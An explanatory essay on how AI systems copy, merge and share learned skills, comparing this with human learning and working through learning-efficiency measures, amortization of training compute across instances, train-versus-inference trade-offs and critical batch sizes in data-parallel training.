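# Copying, merging and sharing learned skills across AI instances: is it learning efficiency or a deployment advantage?

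## Background: why an AI can hand over a skill and a brain cannot

Skill sharing between AI systems means giving one system something another has already learned, so that the second does not have to learn it from scratch. The simplest way is to copy the whole system. Engineers can also combine what several copies have learned separately, transfer only the part of a system that changed, or train one system on another's answers. The skill has to be learned only once, and later users can get it with far fewer resources. People use teachers, books and schools for much the same purpose, but they cannot move a skill directly from one brain to another, because brains and AI systems store what they know differently.

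### Weights, training, inference and instances

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are made of many simple processing units that loosely resemble brain cells. Each connection between two units has a number, called its weight, that sets how strongly the first unit influences the second. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight on that connection, adds up the products, and sends on a signal that depends on the sum. Everything the model has learned is stored in these weights, and there are usually billions of them.

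Training sets the weights. The model produces an output for an example, and an algorithm measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Each weight w becomes w − ηg, where g is the rate at which the error rises as w rises and η is a small number that sets the step size. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), the first and most compute-intensive stage, pre-training, runs through billions or trillions of examples, takes weeks or months, and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers often train the model further on narrower material, such as a large collection of radiological images, to produce a fine-tune of the original.

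Inference is the use of a trained model. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a person asks for help with a trip, and the model produces an itinerary by applying what it learned in training about geography, transport and food. The model's weights stay fixed during inference.

An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own context, meaning the text of the conversation or task so far. A thousand people planning trips at the same time can each use a separate instance of one model. All the instances have the same weights, and only their contexts differ. If a traveler mentions a nut allergy to one instance, the other 999 do not have that information, and it is lost when the conversation ends unless other software saves it. Copying the weights therefore passes on what the model learned in training, but nothing that an instance has picked up while running.

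### Why the weights travel and the connections of a brain do not

Because weights are numbers, they can be stored in a file. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which a fast data-center link of 10 gigabits per second can transfer in about two minutes. Copying takes the same time whether the model took a week or a year to train. The recipient also needs the program that specifies how the units connect, and chips with enough memory to hold everything. With these, the copy can immediately do what the original could.

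The copies do not always run identically. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that a language model can give different answers to the same question even after the user has switched off the random element in its choice of words. This happens because computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 when added from the left, but 101 when the two small numbers are added first. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the largest source of variation is batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Code that keeps the order fixed for every batch size removes the effect. Different chips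 and number formats matter too, and Yuan et al. (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, measured when they make outputs diverge. Their remedy stores each weight in 16 bits but does all the arithmetic in 32. These differences make exact reproducibility harder, but they arise in the calculation, and the file of learned numbers is the same for every copy.

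A brain also learns by changing the strength of its connections, so in principle those strengths might be saved as a file. But mapping a brain's wiring destroys the brain, as Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) explain in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. Researchers fix the tissue chemically after death, cut it into slices often just tens of nanometers thick, and image the slices, typically with an electron microscope. The images show which neurons connect to which, but they capture very little of the molecular detail, such as the types of receptor at each junction, that determines how strong a connection is. The map therefore leaves out much of what a weight would record. A newer method physically expands the tissue before imaging and keeps some of the molecular labels, but inferring how a circuit behaves from its structure alone remains an unsolved problem.

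A human brain is also too large to map yet. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, September 2026) announced the largest map so far by number of neurons, which covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. The map has about 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, and took a decade-long partnership to produce. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many.

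Even with a full list of one person's connection strengths, nobody could copy them into someone else, because no instrument can set the connections of a living brain to chosen values. The list would also have no obvious place to go. The five-millionth weight sits in the same position and does the same job in every copy of a model, but two brains share no such numbering. Fruit flies come close to sharing one. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *Whole brain connectome of fruit fly is most complex brain ever mapped* reports wiring that is largely consistent from animal to animal, with developmental defects in around 0.5% of neurons. The researchers suggest that significant miswiring occurs in all complex brains, including human ones. Nobody has the measurements to say how badly one person's list would fit another person's brain.

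### Mortal and digital computation

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate in physics who helped introduce the standard algorithm for training neural networks, describes the same contrast as a choice between two ways of building a computer. He observes that digital machines use a lot of energy and require precise manufacture, but exactly the same model can run on physically different pieces of hardware. An engineer could give up that benefit and build a learning machine from very low-power analog components, which compute with continuous physical quantities such as voltages. The machine could exploit the quirks of its own parts, but its learned settings would then suit only that machine.

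Hinton calls this second kind of computation "mortal" because the knowledge dies with the hardware. A younger analog machine can acquire the knowledge only by learning to mimic the older one's outputs, and Hinton remarks that "education is a slow and painful process". The same is true of brains. Digital models are immortal in an equally narrow sense. They can survive the total destruction of the computers they run on as long as the connection strengths still exist somewhere, according to the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, which reports on a talk Hinton gave in June 2025.

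Hinton's distinction depends on whether a learner's knowledge can be separated from its hardware, not strictly on whether the learner is biological. An AI system on mortal analog chips would lose the ability to share skills by copying, while a human mind running as software on an ordinary computer, if one were ever produced, would gain it. The discussion of copyable learners began with such software minds, long before there were useful language models.

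### Copyable workers and skill modules

Robin Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) is set in a future in which nobody knows how to write an intelligent program, but scientists can take a brain apart and build a software model that behaves as the original did. Hanson compares making such an "upload" to moving a program onto a new type of computer without understanding how the program works. The central example is a contract lawyer, whose copies need an artificial brain and body but no upbringing or legal training. Each copy can buy its brain and body on credit and repay the loan from its earnings. Copying continues as long as the work pays more than the lowest wage she would accept, so wages fall toward that minimum and a large fraction of contract lawyers end up as copies of one person.

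Hanson expects the same logic to apply to training in trades that no upload has yet learned. If the wage is high enough, someone will finance a copy to learn the trade. The labor of trained copies might then sell for well above the cost of making each additional copy, as software does, to recover a large initial training cost. This is amortization, the spreading of a one-time cost over many users, and Hanson had described it for learned skills by the mid-1990s. The lawyer still learned contract law as a human does, and the gain comes from the number of workers who start with her training. Faster hardware could also speed up her studies, but it would do the same for a single upload with no copies. Hanson also saw limits. A large family of copies might do badly in creative trades for lack of diversity, and for most jobs, most of the learning comes from watching and working with colleagues.

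Copying a whole lawyer is a crude way to obtain her knowledge of contracts. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) described a scenario of "mindless outsourcers", in which advances in neuroscience and AI make it possible to isolate parts of uploaded minds and connect them to parts of others. An upload could then buy time on a commercial arithmetic module instead of knowing arithmetic itself, and uploads that insisted on doing everything themselves would lose to those that bought such services. Bostrom meant this as a warning, because the result could be a rich and complex economy in which nobody is conscious. He was also unsure that it would work, because modules might need training before they could communicate, and a mathematics module might have to fit its language module so closely that standard parts would be almost completely unworkable.

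In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) discusses copying whole minds and sharing parts of them under separate headings. Under "Copyability", Sotala writes that a child needs two or three decades before it can do productive work, citing a cost of $216,000 to $252,000 for the first 18 years in the United States, whereas a digital mind can be copied quickly and costs only the hardware to run it. Under "Transfer of skills", one mind masters a skill, packages it as a self-contained module and shares it with the rest. Sotala credits Bostrom with the extreme case, in which a whole population relies on a very small number of shared modules and each member learns hardly anything for itself.

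The distinction matters because copying a whole mind requires only enough hardware, with no understanding of how the mind works. Transferring a single skill also requires that the skill be separable from everything else the mind does. Sotala says the advantage depends on how modular skills are and how easily minds can be modified. Today's models can be copied whole, since a copied file contains every skill the model has. How well a single skill can be separated from the rest has to be tested by experiment.

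By 2020, when Shulman and Bostrom published *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, fast and exact reproduction was considered one of the most basic features of software, and interest had shifted to its moral consequences. They point out in a footnote that it may be unclear whether an exact copy of a mind is a new individual or another instantiation of the original. This matters for learning too, because we can't work out how much learning each learner needed until we decide how many learners there are.

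### Where the disagreement lies

That count has become important to people who forecast a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates as AI systems improve their own algorithms and training data while the stock of chips stays the same. With the hardware fixed, progress depends on how much more capability better software could get from it. To estimate this, forecasters, including the research organization Forethought, start with the amount of experience and computation a human brain needs to reach expert skill and ask how far AI could improve on it. If the comparison includes sharing, a skill that a million instances use might appear to put AI far past the brain before anyone has improved a learning algorithm. Otherwise, the estimate has to rest on how well a single learner learns, and the forecast has to account for the benefits of sharing separately.

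The forms of sharing differ in what they move. Take a company that has trained a model to prepare tax returns. It can copy the weights and run ten thousand identical instances during filing season. It can also train several copies on different batches of returns and pool the updates, so that one model benefits from all the batches. It can send out only the changes that the tax training made to the weights, as a small add-on called an adapter, or merge the tax model with another trained on payroll. Or it can share what the model produces instead of its weights. Another model can then train on the completed returns, which is called distillation, or work from a written guide to the tricky cases.

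In all of these cases, the company avoids repeating the full learning process for every user. In two abstracts, Hinton has described the advantage of digital minds differently, in one as being better at acquiring knowledge and in the other as being more efficient at sharing it. Both times, the mechanism is copies that average their weight changes. For a forecaster these are different claims. The first is that AI learns more efficiently than a human brain, and the second is that AI has a separate advantage in using what it has learned. Which of them does the tax company's saving support?

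## Four measures of learning efficiency, and what exact copying does to each

"Learning efficiency" can mean at least four things, and copying a trained model improves only two of them. Suppose the tax company trained its model on two million past returns. Training took a week and 10²¹ arithmetic operations (FLOP). The company now runs 10,000 instances of the model.

Sample efficiency is how little data or practice one learner needs to acquire a skill. The model needed two million returns. A human trainee might need a few hundred, which would make the trainee far more sample-efficient. Training-compute efficiency is how little computation one learner needs, and the model needed 10²¹ FLOP. Neither number changes when the company copies the file, because the learning is already over. The copy also has the same learning algorithm as the original, so if the tax authority introduces a new form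 next year, the copy will need as many examples of it as the original would.

Learning cost per instance is the total compute used to acquire the skill divided by the number of instances that use it. If training takes T FLOP and n instances share the result, each one's share is T/n, plus the very small overhead of transferring a file. For the tax company this comes to 10¹⁷ FLOP. Copying has reduced the compute per instance by a factor of 10,000, while T has stayed the same.

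Population learning speed measures how quickly a whole group acquires a skill, in calendar time. The company's 10,000 instances need one week, plus a few minutes for copying. If each instance had to train separately on the same chips, the group would need 10,000 weeks, or about 190 years. People can study at the same time, so 10,000 trainees with enough teachers take no longer than one trainee. But a trainee who joins late needs the full time again, while another instance of the model is ready in minutes.

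The company can also divide the data by the number of instances, but the result doesn't measure how much a model learns from each example. Two million returns divided among 10,000 instances is 200 each, about as few as the human trainee needs, but the model learned to prepare taxes from all two million. The 200 returns are the amount of training per instance, measured in returns instead of FLOP.

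### One human lifetime against a million copies

Dividing by the number of copies can reverse a comparison with the brain. In a "very toy calculation" in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) assume that a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a human lifetime of learning takes about 10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP.

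On the AI side, they consider ASARA ("AI Systems for AI R&D Automation"), their name for AI that can fully automate AI research and development. They assume that training it takes 10²⁸ FLOP. The largest known training run listed by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to produce xAI's Grok 4, so ASARA's would be about 20 times as large. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year, and at that rate a 20-fold increase takes less than two years.

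As a single learner, ASARA is 10,000 times worse than a human in training-compute efficiency (10²⁸/10²⁴). Davidson and Houlden credit this argument to Carl Shulman.

However, the lab can run many instances of the result. Davidson and Houlden assume that the lab has 10²¹ FLOP per second for running ASARA, the same as for training it, and that each FLOP does as much useful research in ASARA as in a human expert's brain. Since a brain uses 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the lab can run 10²¹/10¹⁵ = 1 million human-equivalents.

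If we count only one learner, the training run used 10²⁸ FLOP, which is 10,000 times the human figure of 10²⁴. If we count n instances, the training compute per instance is 10²⁸/n FLOP, which equals the human figure at 10,000 copies. At a million copies it is 10²² FLOP, a hundredth of the human figure.

These results depend on uncertain inputs. Davidson and Houlden say the gap for a single learner could be anywhere from two to six orders of magnitude, which puts the break-even point anywhere from 100 copies to a million. If the gap is six orders of magnitude, a million copies would only bring ASARA level with a human. Their forecast doesn't divide the gap by the number of copies, because they want to know how much better training could become. They estimate separately how far it could surpass the brain.

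In calendar time, 10²⁸ FLOP at 10²¹ FLOP per second takes 10⁷ seconds, or about four months, while a human takes 30 years. ASARA learns about 100 times as fast as a person despite doing 10,000 times as much computation, because the lab's chips do a million times as many operations per second as a brain. This speed-up comes from hardware and would exist with a single copy. Copying saves time when the lab wants a million trained instances. Training each one separately on the same chips would take 10¹³ seconds, or more than 300,000 years, but with copying all of them are ready in about four months.

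### What counts as one instance

The million in this calculation is a number of human-equivalents, but the lab might count instances instead. Davidson and Houlden define ASARA as AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human. A lab with 1,000 researchers would then have 30,000 instances doing the work of 900,000 people, or roughly a million. Dividing 10²⁸ FLOP by 30,000 instances gives about 3 × 10²³ FLOP each, which is about a third of the compute a human's learning takes. Dividing by a million gives a hundredth.

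| What the lab counts | Number | Training FLOP for each | Compared with a human's 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained models | 1 | 10²⁸ | 10,000 times more |
| Research posts filled | 1,000 | 10²⁵ | 10 times more |
| Instances thinking at 30 times human speed | 30,000 | 3 × 10²³ | 3 times less |
| Human-equivalents | 1,000,000 | 10²² | 100 times less |

All four rows describe the same lab on the same day. The single trained model is the right unit for measuring how hard the skill was to learn. For comparing the learning compute of two workforces, hours of work are probably a better unit than heads. A person who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years provides 80,000 hours of work for 10²⁴ FLOP of learning, or about 1.25 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per hour. To match that ratio, ASARA has to deliver 800 million hours of human-speed work. A million human-equivalents running day and night would do this in 800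 hours, or about 33 days. With 30,000 instances at 30 times human speed, it would take 37 days, and the difference comes only from rounding 900,000 up to a million. Counting hours removes the ambiguity about instances, but it makes the result depend on how long the lab uses the model before replacing it.

It also depends on how much machine work equals an hour of human work, which is hard to pin down even for existing systems. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* tried several methods. It estimated that OpenAI's chips for running models could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP a day, which corresponds to about 100,000 workers if each brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. But GPT-5 also produced around 19 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, so by this measure there would be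 about 80 million workers.

A GPT-5 token may not be worth as much as a human one, so Epoch AI also looked at software tasks that take a person an hour. GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for each, which implies between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Combining the two token-based methods gave a median of 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. This estimate covers only tasks the model could already do. The median is still 70 times the estimate based on brain computation, and any measure of the training resources used per worker would change by the same factor. A break-even number of copies is therefore a rough guide at best, and a result of "two orders of magnitude better than a human" could disappear if the unit changed.

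### The same comparison in data

Counting data instead of computation makes a single AI learner look even worse. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel (2026) estimates that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million words from birth to adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. If a token is roughly a word, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens has seen 50,000 times as many words as a person, and one trained on 200 trillion has seen a million times as many.

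These ratios are also the number of copies at which each copy's share of the training data equals what a person takes in. If a million instances share a model that learned from 100 trillion tokens, each one's share is 100 million, half of a person's intake. Patel, a podcaster and essayist, points out that the learning can be "amortized across billions of sessions", and each session is a separate instance. Spread over a billion sessions, 100 trillion tokens comes to 100,000 each, about the length of a novel, but this doesn't mean the model could have learned everything it knows from that much text.

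The size of the gap in sample efficiency is disputed. One objection is that evolution gave humans a head start equivalent to a model's early training. Patel replies that the human genome is only about 3 gigabytes, with 1 to 2% of it coding for proteins, while leading models take up terabytes. Evolution may have found good settings for learning, but the genome is too small to hold the learned weights. Another objection is that the count of human data leaves out everything a child sees, hears and feels. Patel accepts that including it could raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, but notes that people who are blind or deaf from birth have the same general intelligence as everyone else.

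A further objection is that larger models need less data, and the brain is much larger than any current model. Patel answers this with the standard formula for how a language model's error falls with scale: error = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ. N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments. If a and b are equal, reaching a given error takes the least compute when the two fractions are equal. Making the model infinitely large would then remove A/Nᵃ, so B/Dᵇ could double without changing the total error. That would let the developer divide D by 2^(1/b), or about 10 if b is around 0.3. The gap to be explained is a factor of 50,000 or more, so on this argument humans must learn in a way that the formula does not describe.

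*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* puts more weight on what learners know before they start. It cites a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, who redrew a simple platform game so that players could no longer recognize objects such as ladders and spikes. Human players who had finished the original in under two minutes took more than 20 minutes on the redrawn version. On this view, a teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours is adding a skill to nearly two decades of general training. The essay also gives a higher estimate than Patel does of a child's sensory experience, possibly as much data as the text that leading models train on, or more. In a comment on the essay, the researcher Steven Byrnes agreed that the driving comparison is unfair as usually stated. But he argued that no current algorithm could learn to drive from 30 hours of practice, even after 18 years of general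 experience in virtual worlds, videos and books, so a difference remains even when both learners get the same data.

The essay's more useful point is that developers can often improve sample efficiency by using more computation. Training on the same text up to four times lowers a model's error almost as much as training on the same total amount of new text. A game-playing system called EfficientZero V2 beat the average human baseline on a set of Atari games after two hours of play, partly by planning with a learned model of each game and reanalyzing its old experience. Methods like these reduce the data a learner needs but increase the computation it does for each piece of data. A developer could therefore match human sample efficiency while falling further behind humans in training-compute efficiency. Exact copying improves neither measure, whichever side is right about the size of the gap.

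Patel argues that AI companies tolerate such inefficient learners for economic reasons. He imagines a person with a learning disability who had to read every public repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, before becoming a competent developer. Nobody would pay for that education, because the person would be old before finishing it and could then work on only one project at a time. A model that learns equally badly can work on a huge number of projects at once, so its developer can be "ludicrously inefficient" in training and still make a profit.

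### Why copying justifies heavier training

Patel's argument implies that the right amount to spend on training depends on how much the model will be used. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made this precise in an essay for Epoch AI about what they call the "train-once-deploy-many" property of AI. Developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of chips, although each instance needs only a few dozen to run, a ratio no employer could justify for one human worker.

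Let T be the computation a lab uses to train a model, I the computation it uses to run the model (inference), and f(T, I) the output it gets, such as lines of code of a certain quality. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that running twice as many copies of one model doubles the output, so f(T, I) = g(T) × I, where g(T) depends only on the training computation.

They also assume that a lab can trade training against inference. If it divides the training compute by some number x, it can keep output the same by multiplying the inference compute by xᶜ:

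f(T, I) = f(T/x, I × xᶜ)

The constant c is the number of orders of magnitude of inference that one order of magnitude of training can replace. The equation holds for any x, so setting x = T gives f(T, I) = f(1, I × Tᶜ). Output is proportional to inference compute, so the right-hand side equals g(1) × I × Tᶜ. Since g(1) is a fixed number, output is proportional to I × Tᶜ.

If c is 1, a lab that doubles only its inference compute doubles its output, because it runs twice as many copies. Doubling only the training compute also doubles the output, because each copy gets more done with the same inference compute. Doubling both gives four times the output for twice the compute. A human economy can also more than double its output when it doubles its people and capital, because more researchers find better methods. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AI systems get increasing returns from better methods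 too, in addition to those from scaling training and inference together.

The size of the gain depends on c, and the evidence for its value is rough. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* relies on a 2023 survey by Villalobos and Atkinson of techniques for trading one kind of compute for the other. Removing less useful weights from a network trades about one order of magnitude of training for one of inference. Tree search in game-playing programs trades 1.6 orders of magnitude for 1.6. Training a smaller model on more data trades 1.2 orders of magnitude of training for only 0.7 of inference, while generating many answers and checking them with little compute trades 3 for 6. These ratios correspond to values of c from about 0.6 to 2, so doubling both kinds of compute would multiply output by 3 to 8.

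A comparison of existing models fits this range. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compared how many tokens models need to score 0.70 on GPQA-diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300, about 14 times as many. Models with less training compute tend to be smaller and usually need less computation per token, so the difference in total computation was probably less than 14-fold.

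The trade may be worse for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* discusses Toby Ord's observation that the same improvement on a mathematics test would take either 100 times more inference or about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. That would put c at 0.5, and doubling both kinds of compute would multiply output by 2.8. But the published charts had no numbers on the relevant axis, and the essay expresses reluctance to draw strong conclusions from a few points.

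The formula also shows how training should grow with use. Suppose a lab spends 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference. If c is 1, it can train ten times as heavily and produce the same output with a tenth of the inference, which cuts its total compute from 101 units to 20. In general, the total for a given output is lowest when a fraction c/(1 + c) of it goes to training, which is half when c is 1 and two-thirds when c is 2. If demand then grows a hundredfold and c is 1, the lab uses the least compute by training ten times as heavily and running ten times as much inference. A model with many users is therefore worth training much more heavily than a model with few, and one model can have so many users because it can be copied.

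Developers already act on this by overtraining small models, which means training them on far more data than would be best if training compute were the only concern. A common rule of thumb for minimizing training compute is 20 tokens per weight. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, cite the smallest model in Meta's Llama 3 family, which has 8 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per weight. Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token, so that model took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Suppose a model with 20 billion weights would perform equally well after 3 trillion tokens. Training it would take half as much compute, 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

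However, running a model takes about 2 FLOP per weight per token, so the smaller model saves 2.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP on every token it produces. Zhao and Ren's break-even volume is the extra training compute divided by the saving per token, which is 15 trillion tokens in this example. A service producing 19 trillion tokens a day, as Epoch AI estimated for GPT-5, would make up the extra training compute within a day. The developer has chosen the model with the worse training-compute efficiency because it uses less compute overall.

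*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested this choice directly for cases where a model makes many attempts at each problem. The researchers used 106 saved models with between 5 million and 901 million weights and measured how often at least one attempt succeeded on eight kinds of task. All models got the same inference budget, so the smaller ones could make more attempts. The best models were much smaller and more heavily trained than the usual rule recommends. The researchers then trained such models from scratch. These beat the conventional ones and kept their advantage after further training on example answers. All the models had fewer than a billion weights, so the predictions for leading systems are extrapolations.

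Some of the inefficiency of AI training is therefore a choice, because copying makes overtraining worthwhile. But overtraining can't explain much of a 10,000-fold gap with the brain, since it only doubled the training compute in the Llama example.

Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge limits to their result. They assume stable prices, but a large increase in AI output would push prices down. The trade between training and inference also works over only a few orders of magnitude. This is less of a problem than it sounds, because a lab that doubles both budgets keeps the ratio between them the same, and the trade has to hold only near that ratio. Even then, output can't grow faster than compute forever, because producing a token would eventually have to take less than one FLOP, which is impossible. For any given task, more training eventually brings no meaningful improvement, and the extra returns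 stop there.

### What bounds the saving

Copying a file costs almost nothing, but every copy needs chips to run on. *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay that Patel developed with Erdil and Besiroglu, describes a company that can add another copy of a world-class engineer for pennies and is limited only by compute. In Davidson and Houlden's example, a million human-equivalents share the training, which comes to 10²² FLOP each. Running each one takes another 10²² FLOP in the first four months and about 3 × 10²² FLOP over a full year. With ten times as many chips, the lab could run ten million human-equivalents and cut each one's share of training to 10²¹ FLOP, but the total compute for each over the year would fall by only about a fifth. Once many copies share the training, most of the remaining compute goes to inference, which copying does not reduce.

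The number of copies also depends on how much computation each one needs. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* points out that developers who improve performance by using more inference per request can run fewer copies at once. If ASARA needed ten times as much computation as a brain to do one person's work, the lab could run only 100,000 human-equivalents, and each one's share of the training computation would rise to 10²³ FLOP.

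Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. If agent capacity keeps growing at that rate, the number of copies could rise tenfold in about a year and a half. But Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

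For other skills, demand is the tighter limit. The tax company could make a million copies of its model, but if its clients' returns keep only 10,000 busy, the training cost is still spread over 10,000. The company also has to decide how heavily to train the model before it knows how many clients will come. Zhao and Ren show that average demand is enough to calculate the expected saving, but not the chance of making one. Suppose a developer overtrains a small model that needs to produce 15 trillion tokens to break even, with a 10% chance of demand for 300 trillion tokens and a 90% chance of no demand. Average demand is 30 trillion tokens, so the expected saving is positive, but the developer has a 90% chance of losing money.

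Amortization helps least with a skill that only one user needs. If n is 1, the resources used for learning per instance equal the total, so amortization can't make up for poor sample efficiency. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes how AI might learn human jobs after a period of very rapid progress. For a common job, 1,000 people could record their screens and wear head cameras, and in four months they would collect about 300 years of experience for every future copy to share. For skills specific to one position, the AI would have to shadow the one person who does the work, like an apprentice. A company might also share its data only if the resulting model works for it alone, which would again spread the learning over fewer users.

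Research raises a related problem, because its methods go out of date. Forethought expects that AI will first match human researchers through numbers, speed and knowledge, while still needing much more data than a person to learn something new. Today's models learned established techniques from millions of human-written explanations and examples, but a technique an AI has just invented has none. The lab could generate many examples and train every copy on them, but it would have to recover the cost before another new technique replaced this one.

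## Many copies learning at once and pooling what they learn

In the examples so far, one model learned a skill and its copies received the result. Copies can also divide the learning by each studying different material and combining what they learn. Hinton describes thousands of identical agents that look at thousands of different datasets and average their weight changes. In his view, this is why chatbots such as GPT-4 and Gemini "can learn thousands of times more than any one person".

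The tax company could give ten copies of its untrained model 200,000 returns each, instead of giving all two million to one. The ten would finish sooner. Whether they would also need fewer returns in total depends on the effect of averaging the copies. If the company averages them after every step, it can work out the answer with simple arithmetic.

### Why averaging amounts to a larger batch

A training algorithm usually adjusts a model's weights after a batch of examples, not after each one. It calculates a gradient for each example, which measures how quickly the error changes as each weight increases, then adjusts the weights using the average gradient.

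Suppose a model has a single weight of 0.5 and a step size of 0.1, and four tax returns give gradients of 2, 4, −1 and 3. If one model processes all four, it gets an average gradient of 2 and changes the weight to 0.5 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.3. If two copies process two returns each, the first averages 2 and 4 to get 3 and changes its weight to 0.2, while the second averages −1 and 3 to get 1 and changes its weight to 0.4. The average of 0.2 and 0.4 is 0.3, the same weight the single model got.

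The same holds for any number of copies. If K copies each process b examples, the average of their averages is

(1/K) × [sum over copies of (1/b) × (sum of that copy's gradients)] = (1/Kb) × (sum of all the gradients)

The right-hand side is the gradient that one model would calculate from a batch of K × b examples. All the copies start the next step with the same new weights, so they match the single model at every step, apart from rounding. If some copies process more examples than others, their gradients need more weight in the average. Training methods for large models tend to rescale the gradient before applying it, so engineers average the gradients first, and every copy then applies the same rescaled step.

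Engineers call this data-parallel training, and it is the standard way to train a large model. A "single learner" that trains on tens of thousands of chips is already many copies that average their updates at every step. Hinton's thousands of agents and one learner with a very large batch therefore describe the same training run. The copies process as many examples and do as much arithmetic as the single learner with that batch, but they finish sooner because they work at the same time. This pooling improves population learning speed but not sample efficiency, which gets worse if the batch becomes too large.

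### How many copies are useful

*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) explains when a batch becomes too large. The gradient from one example is a noisy estimate of the direction that would reduce the error on all the data. Averaging over B independent examples divides the variance of that estimate by B. In a small batch the estimate is mostly noise, so doubling the batch almost doubles the progress per step. Once the batch is so large that two random batches give almost the same gradient, little noise is left to remove, and doubling the batch adds almost no progress.

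In their theory, a step with batch size B makes 1/(1 + B_crit/B) of the progress that a step without noise would make. B_crit is the critical batch size, at which the noise is about as large as the signal. If S_min is the number of noise-free steps that the model would need, the actual number of steps is

S = S_min(1 + B_crit/B)

Each step uses B examples, so the number of examples processed is

E = B × S = E_min(1 + B/B_crit)

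where E_min = S_min × B_crit is the smallest number of examples that would do, which training approaches with very small batches. At the critical batch size, steps and examples are both twice their minimum. Going to ten times the critical size cuts the steps from 2 to 1.1 times the minimum, but raises the examples from 2 to 11 times the minimum.

Suppose that for the tax model S_min is 1,000 steps and B_crit is 1,000 returns, and that each copy processes 100 returns per step. If communication takes no time and 2,000 steps take a week, the formulas give:

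| Copies | Returns per step | Steps | Returns processed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 11,000 | 1.1 million | 38.5 days |
| 10 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 million | 7 days |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,100 | 11 million | 3.9 days |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 1,010 | 101 million | 3.5 days |

Going from one copy to ten shortens training by a month and less than doubles the number of returns processed. Adding another 90 copies shortens it by three more days, but the 100 copies process 5.5 times as many returns as the ten did. If the company has only two million returns, the larger groups have to process the same ones repeatedly. Training takes at least three and a half days with any number of copies, because each step has to start from the weights that the previous step produced.

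McCandlish and colleagues tested the theory on eight tasks, and it predicted the largest useful batch size to within about an order of magnitude. That size ranged from tens of thousands of examples for image recognition to millions for the video game Dota 2. It also grew during training. Early on, nearly every example pushes the weights the same way. Later, the examples push in more varied directions, so a model has to average more of them to find the right one.

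Later work kept the idea of a critical batch size but changed the numbers. The 2018 derivation assumes plain gradient descent and an error surface that curves equally in all directions, and neither assumption holds for language models. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the limit directly. They continued training saved versions of two OLMo language models, with 1 and 7 billion weights, trying several batch sizes on each version for 2 billion tokens. They counted a batch as too large when it raised the loss, the standard measure of prediction error, by more than 0.01. For both models, the limit started near zero, rose quickly and leveled off at around 4,096 documents, or about 17 million tokens. The 2018 method underestimated it by several orders of magnitude. By starting with a small batch and doubling it twice as the limit rose, they trained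 the smaller model to a slightly lower loss in 43% fewer steps.

The limit also depends on the total amount of training. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a formula that Zhang and colleagues fitted in 2024, in which the critical batch size is 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens for a run of D tokens. *Power Lines* (2025) also reports a power law in D. For a run of 10 trillion tokens, the formula gives a batch of about 30 million tokens and about 340,000 steps, but the first paper used it only for far smaller runs, of up to 152 billion tokens. With a hundred times as much data, a lab can use a batch only about nine times as large, so it needs about 11 times as many steps even if it adds enough copies to process the larger batch in parallel.

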